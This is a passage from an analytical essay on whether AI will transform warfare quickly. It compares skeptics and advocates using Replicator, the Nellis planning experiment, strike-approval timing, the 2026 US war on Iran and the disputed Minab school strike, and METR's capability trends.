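Rivalry and divided responsibility were bigger problems in Replicator, a program the Pentagon started in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had already struggled against jamming in Ukraine. Replicator had no budget line of its own, so it had to rely on the military services' money and existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then bought the Switchblade's airframe and munition. Units received the drones without any new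 doctrine for using them.

CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) similarly blames slow adoption on bureaucracy, acquisition and culture rather than ethics policy. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* adds that other countries may not be so slow, since American purchasing can't keep up with China, which adapts by drawing on civilian industry, or Russia, which adapts by experimenting in battle. If so, the obstacles Gady describes are real, but some of them are specific to the United States.

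### What a total war would change

Steckler assesses separately what a total war would do to each of the eight barriers.

| Barrier | What it involves | Likely effect of total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry enough computing power; the best object-detection models that fit on such devices perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may not yield |
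| Cultural inertia | Officers prefer familiar equipment and fit new systems in around it | Persists early on, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Slow purchasing and scattered responsibility | Speeds up |
| Political obstacles | Congress protects old programs and passes budgets late | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Labor is expensive, and batteries, rare earths and simpler chips come largely from China | Output rises, but the shortages and costs remain |
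| Testing and evaluation | Complex weapons can need years of trials | Speeds up, down to a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | Units need training, doctrine, airspace, radio frequencies and supplies | Remains highly complex |
| Oversight | People must approve missions and the use of force | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

Urgency can shorten testing, but only to a point. Ukraine used to take one to two years to approve an unmanned system and can now do it in as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it". That works for a drone costing a few hundred dollars but less well for a bomber. The United States rushed the B-29 into production during the Second World War, and engine trouble destroyed more of the aircraft than enemy fire did.

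Integration can be slow even when the equipment already exists. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and several more months passed before Ukraine could fly them consistently, even though it was fighting for survival and F-16s had been in service for decades. This is probably the study's best evidence that integration can be slow even in wartime, though the donors caused some of the wait.

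### A strike in five steps

Even a force that has adopted AI may speed up less than expected. Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes, with 20 minutes for each of five steps: finding a target, identifying it, choosing a weapon, clearing the airspace and getting approval. If AI cuts identification to 2 minutes, that step becomes ten times as fast, but the strike still takes 82 minutes.

If AI cut each of the four steps other than approval to 2 minutes, the strike would take 28 minutes, 20 of them spent on approval. Better software could then save at most another 8 minutes, so any further gain would have to come from changing how commanders give approval. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for approval in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. With the other four steps taking 8 minutes, the strike would take about 13 minutes with the Iraq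 wait and up to 68 with the Afghanistan wait.

The arithmetic partly counts against the skeptics. Each step that AI shortens saves 18 minutes, but the first saving cuts the total by 18 percent, while the fourth, from 46 minutes to 28, cuts it by 39 percent. A force that applies AI to one step at a time could look almost unchanged for years and then speed up quite suddenly.

Approval also limits the number of strikes. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each target can check three an hour. If software proposes 30 an hour, the force can assign ten officers, ignore most of the proposals, or spend only two minutes on each. Two-minute checks would remove the delay but make automation bias more likely.

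### The planning experiment at Nellis

Planning may be one step that AI can soon shorten. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system and human planners each produced courses of action, the alternative plans a staff gives its commander. A plan was viable, essentially, if it could work with the fuel and forces available. The AI system took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its plans were viable and tactically valid. The human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

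The experiment was a two-week sprint, and the vendor of the winning tool had standardized the data, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated written material before the software received the problem. The time of under a minute excludes this preparation, which Project Linchpin's trouble with unlabeled data suggests would be the slow part in an ordinary headquarters. A viable plan can also still lose to an enemy who does something unexpected. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Even so, a usable draft in a minute would be a large gain for a staff that now needs 19 minutes, provided the data are ready.

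Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to test a smaller headquarters, with fewer people to compile information but about as many as now to coordinate it and take responsibility for it. Such a staff could disperse more easily and would be harder to detect. But it might cope badly if the enemy cut its network or killed a section chief, because a headquarters relies partly on spare people to survive such losses. Their proposal is only for a trial, so the organizational change Gady thinks necessary has barely begun, even where the software looks ready.

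### Do the barriers predict how long adoption will take?

A list of barriers can explain a delay but not predict how long it will last. THAAD, an American missile defense system, took 16 years to get from contract to fielding. The Fire Scout, an unmanned naval helicopter, was cleared for operations seven years after a 2012 contract. The Army spent twelve years replacing its fitness test, which involved no new technology. But LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, was flying in combat less than a year after a small firm won a $30 million contract for it. All four had to pass through the same department. "Slow" could therefore mean anything from months to well over a decade, and a system's cost and complexity seem to predict its timetable better than the number of barriers it faces.

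By that standard, language models should spread faster than autonomous weapons. They need no airframes or catapults, developers can update them centrally, and testing them costs less. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and turns it into options for commanders, and in August it added a military version of ChatGPT to its internal AI platform. But access doesn't guarantee adoption, and Steckler expects software to run into distrust and institutional inertia too. Computing power could also become a constraint. Ukraine's network of data centers and front-line computers is already under strain.

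The technical barriers are also the most likely to go out of date. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that all unmanned systems still needed at least one human pilot, a month after the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia had apparently flown without any. A forecast of slow change is safer if it depends on retraining officers, rewriting doctrine and building factories, which take time however good the software gets. Those obstacles slow units that fight with physical machines the most, so headquarters staffs may rely on AI years before the units they command do.

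## The case for a fast AI revolution in war, and the replies to it

People who expect AI to transform war quickly know about most of these obstacles, and some describe them as bluntly as Gady does. They still think war will change fast and that armed forces unable to keep up will lose.

### Robots first, soldiers last

Mark Milley was the highest-ranking US military officer, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, from 2019 to 2023. In *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, Milley and Schmidt (2024) predicted that increasingly autonomous weapons and powerful algorithms would dominate future wars. They expected the next major conflict to bring AI into every part of military planning and execution. Staffs might simulate an operation thousands of times before ordering it. Ground robots would probably lead the first phase of the fighting, and soldiers would rely on machines to clear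 minefields and draw enemy fire.

Their case rests partly on history. Before the Second World War every advanced country had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany led the way in combining them and overran almost all of Europe in 18 months. Their case also rests on cost. Ten FPV drones, which can cost $500 each, can immobilize a $10 million tank, 2,000 times their combined price. When Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the attack cost at most $100 million and the interceptions more than $2 billion, so a defender who stops nearly everything can still run out of money or missiles.

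The German example is awkward for Milley and Schmidt because Germany lost. They answer that its early lead could have been decisive if it had run its industry better, made better strategic choices or built an atomic bomb first. That is plausible, but it makes the result depend on strategy and industry as well as new weapons, which is close to what Gady wrote in 2015.

Schmidt has since gone further, calling the arrival of AI and drones in combat "the largest revolution in military affairs in history", as quoted by Gardels in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*. Schmidt expects AI to support every weapon, and wants people to supervise the whole system and step in when something looks wrong, without necessarily approving each shot. Schmidt says that Ukrainian drone units caused 96 percent of Russian casualties in March 2026, and cites this as evidence of the pressure to move people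 away from the front. That figure is far above most other estimates and, like them, is weak evidence about AI. Schmidt also expects the front line to become a new no man's land where sensors and drones can hit anything that moves, which sounds much like the high-tech war of attrition that the IISS warned of in 2020.

Schmidt has money at stake because he invests in drone companies, and Gardels says Schmidt has also founded some. The 2024 essay recommends that the Pentagon buy more from startups, since venture-backed firms had received less than one percent of its contracts the year before. That advice may well be right, but it would help investors like Schmidt.

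### Petraeus and Flanagan share Gady's main premise

Petraeus, who joined the private-equity firm KKR in 2013, and Flanagan make a more careful case. They admit that only thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, compared with millions that are remotely controlled, and that human pilots ran the all-drone assault near Kharkiv. They expect "autonomy from launch" to come next. Machines would carry out a whole mission within limits set by a commander, coordinating with each other and choosing among authorized actions when they lose contact.

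The advantage would be speed. If an enemy rocket launcher stays in one place for ten minutes and approval takes twenty, the strike will come too late, however good the software is. Petraeus and Flanagan conclude that the side that waits for human approval will lose, but they would keep some approvals. For example, a commander might let machines attack armored vehicles in a certain corridor but require a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a school. The jamming that makes autonomy attractive would also block that confirmation, so the machines would have to hold their fire near schools, which would reduce the speed advantage.

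Petraeus and Flanagan agree with Gady on concepts and organization. They expect victory to go to the side that first works out how to use autonomous formations and then redesigns command, organization and training to match. A military that only buys the machines, they write, will have "autonomous trinkets instead of autonomous warfare". They also supply some of the best evidence for slow adoption. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise doctrine. In March 2026, when they wrote, the United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and had not told any major command to write one.

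Gady infers from this that change will be slow, while Petraeus and Flanagan infer that armed forces must hurry. Both can be right, because Gady is making a forecast and they are giving advice. If adoption is as uneven as Gady expects, armed forces have more reason to hurry, because the danger comes from the one rival that adapts early. Whether hurrying would work is less clear. By Petraeus and Flanagan's account, the United States took 13 years to change its strategy in Vietnam and eight to develop an effective one in Afghanistan. But the Army and Marine Corps published a new counterinsurgency manual in 2006, only ten months after starting to draft it.

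### Four questions

Paul Scharre of CNAS is hard to place in either camp. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he argues that intelligent swarms of thousands of drones are coming and will react faster than human pilots can. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes a possible tipping point after which combat would be too fast for people to help control, and worries that nobody knows how to end a war fought at that speed. Yet the essay's main precedent is the period between the world wars, when armed forces had two decades to learn how to use tanks, submarines and aircraft. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation.

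The authors differ less over whether AI matters than over four narrower questions.

| | What counts as transformation? | At which level of war? | How soon? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gady | New technology changes who prevails | The outcome of a confrontation | Slowly, with no date | Forces that also change their concepts and organization |
| Milley and Schmidt | Autonomous weapons and algorithms dominate the fighting | Tactics, planning and procurement | By the next major conflict | States that reform, and poorer groups that can afford drones |
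| Petraeus and Flanagan | Formations of machines coordinate without human intervention | The tempo and command of battle | Already emerging; formations will follow | Whoever develops the concepts first |
| Scharre | Swarms and AI planning force a new kind of command | Battles and the balance of military power | More autonomy soon; full adoption takes longer | Weaker states and groups catch up with the United States |

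Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for what counts as transformation. Drones that kill most of the infantry in a sector have transformed the fighting there by Schmidt's standard, but have changed nothing by Gady's if the front stays where it is. Gady's standard is demanding, because few weapons have ever decided a war between well-matched opponents. A skeptic who insists on it will nearly always be right, but will miss changes that matter a great deal to the soldiers involved.

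Other skeptics apply an almost equally demanding standard for what counts as a military revolution. In War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, Layton Mandle argues that small drones have not affected strategic outcomes, made conventional armed forces obsolete or dramatically reshaped them, and so are not revolutionary. Anthony King, writing in War on the Rocks, sees little chance of swarms replacing troops or computers replacing commanders, and notes that military revolutions have often turned out less radical than their advocates first presumed. Salinas and LeVay, also in War on the Rocks, revised some of their earlier views and now say that the success of drones may expose institutional failure and a lack of combined arms. They argue that Rome's disciplined infantry lost its dominance because the institutions that produced it had collapsed, not because its successor was inherently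 better.

None of these writers is responding to Gady. Few published responses name him. The main ones are Panda's friendly reply in 2015, Gilchrist's use of the "tech-crazed world" line in 2018, and the War on the Rocks article that credits him on weather and terrain.

### The war on Iran

In 2026, the United States used AI on a large scale against another state. Project Maven began in 2017 as the US military's first AI project, to help analysts sift through imagery and video, according to the Hoover Institution. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, now pools intelligence from many sources in a single interface. It is a decision-support system, software that gathers data and proposes targets or plans for a human to approve. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made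 by Anthropic, through Maven, and conclude that AI is "now at the heart of American warfighting".

Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November 2026. Over the 39 days from 28 February to 8 April, the United States conducted more than 13,000 strikes, or about 330 a day. Scharre says planners used AI to rank targets and put together strike packages, often when aircraft already in the air needed new targets. This was probably the first significant use of large language models on a battlefield. It came only a few years after the models became widely available, which is quick by the Pentagon's standards.

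The results were poor. When Scharre was writing, Iran's government was still in power and had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not achieved its objectives. Iran had launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and had destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. The United States had used about half of its Patriot interceptors, which cost $4 million each, more than 100 times as much as the Shahed drones they may have to shoot down. Two weeks into the war, Petraeus and Flanagan had written that the campaign was successfully targeting Iran's leaders, missile stockpiles and drones. They may have been right, but the campaign had not forced Iran to agree to terms.

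John Arquilla, a long-time defense analyst, argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air power failed yet again, even with AI. He does not dismiss new weapons, and King lists him among the scholars who think killer drone swarms may be imminent. Steckler's study for the Carnegie Endowment similarly found that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but had not brought strategic success or changed the nature of how America fights.

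If air power failed "yet again", though, the failure may have more to do with bombing than with AI. Bombing campaigns disappointed governments long before software could choose targets. Maven was supposed to produce more targets faster, and it apparently did. The war therefore supports the advocates' claims about tempo and Gady's about outcomes. Iran's campaign supports Schmidt's point about cheap weapons, but it probably relied little on AI, since most drones still depend on remote pilots or simple automation such as preset waypoints.

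Gady had already imagined a fast, precise campaign that went much better than this one. *Is the U.S. Ready for War With China?*, an October 2025 Foreign Policy article adapted from his book on the subject, describes American forces answering an invasion of Taiwan by firing more than 33,000 precision-guided munitions at over 8,500 locations. The strikes work so well that China's leaders, cut off from their forces and losing their weapons, might panic and fire a nuclear weapon over open water as a warning, which Washington might misread. This argument does not depend on the technology falling short. Some advocates of speed share the concern about escalation. Petraeus and Flanagan worry that autonomous forces could escalate within minutes without any commander intending it, and Schmidt considers the case for AI-driven speed weakest where nuclear weapons are involved.

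### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Arquilla says it killed 150 people, including 120 children, and Newsweek also reports about 120 children killed. The school stood next to a facility of the Iranian Revolutionary Guard Corps.

The cause is still disputed. Arquilla writes that AI used data from before the school opened a decade ago, and that the people approving the strike did not check it against recent satellite images. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* of September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in The Next Web in June that a human makes the final decision, as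 other executives have said of such systems, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

Old data can mislead a staff that uses no AI, so the outdated intelligence doesn't prove over-reliance on AI. That charge depends on whether somebody would have noticed the school if the software had not sped up the targeting. Arquilla thinks somebody would have. He calculates that with about 500 targets hit a day in the opening weeks, each one got just under three minutes of analysis. But that assumes targets were analyzed one at a time. If 20 teams had worked around the clock, each target could have had nearly an hour. Nobody can tell from the daily total how carefully targets were checked without knowing how many people were checking them.

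Even careful staffs will hit more wrong places as the number of strikes grows. If one entry in a thousand in a target database is out of date and nobody catches it, 13,000 strikes will hit 13 wrong places. An air force limited to 1,000 strikes in the same period would hit one. According to Arquilla, the Air Force's goal is 1,000 targets an hour, which would leave people under four seconds for each decision if they made them one at a time.

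### AI abilities that double within months

Progress in AI itself may challenge Gady's skepticism more than anything that happened in Iran. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

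At that rate, the horizon would grow roughly 18-fold in the 15 months of a quick NATO doctrine revision and 47-fold in the 20 months of a slow one. Any argument that AI can't do some military job is therefore likely to be outdated before an army finishes writing the rules for it. Even *War and Technology* (2026), a paper in the French journal Politique étrangère which holds that technology has never overturned the principles of war, lists the prospect of general AI among three developments that may now amount to a real revolution.

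METR's tasks are very different from battlefield conditions, and a weapon that works half the time on its hardest tasks may be unusable near friendly troops. Still, better models help engineers write guidance software and staffs write plans, so some of the progress will carry over to war.

The more important reply is that the speed of change in combat may still depend on how quickly armed forces adopt AI. Raska (2026) writes in *Caught Between* that drones and AI can evolve within months, while doctrine, procurement and force structures take years to change. Faster technical progress widens that gap and doesn't necessarily speed up adoption. Scharre agrees that AI spreads faster than armed forces can integrate it, and thinks adopting a tool first matters more than inventing it. He cites Stephen Biddle's finding that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three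 years apart in military technology. If both sides have similar weapons, the outcome has to depend mostly on how they use them.

One weakness of this reply is that better AI may be easier to adopt. Users need less training for a model that accepts orders in plain language than for one with a complicated interface, and the model can also help draft the doctrine. The Pentagon has given three million people access to language models, and more than a million have used them. This shows that software can spread quickly through an organization, but using it to summarize emails doesn't change how the army fights.

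Gady's premise that technology needs new concepts and organization survives these arguments best, since his opponents accept it. His premise that the enemy responds also holds up fairly well, even against much smarter machines. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that opponents in war quickly learn to avoid being predictable. Suppose a convoy picks one of two roads by tossing a coin, and the enemy can ambush only one. Better reasoning won't help the enemy guess right more than half the time. But the enemy doesn't have to guess if a drone sees the convoy set out, so better sensors could still defeat an unpredictable opponent.

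The weakest premise in Gady's argument is that analysts overestimate new technology. That may have been true of missiles in 2015, but Gilchrist's date of 2060 or later for mature military AI was too late. Gady's point that only war can test a force and its weapons still holds. It applies to METR's results as much as to forecasts, because METR's tests don't include an enemy.
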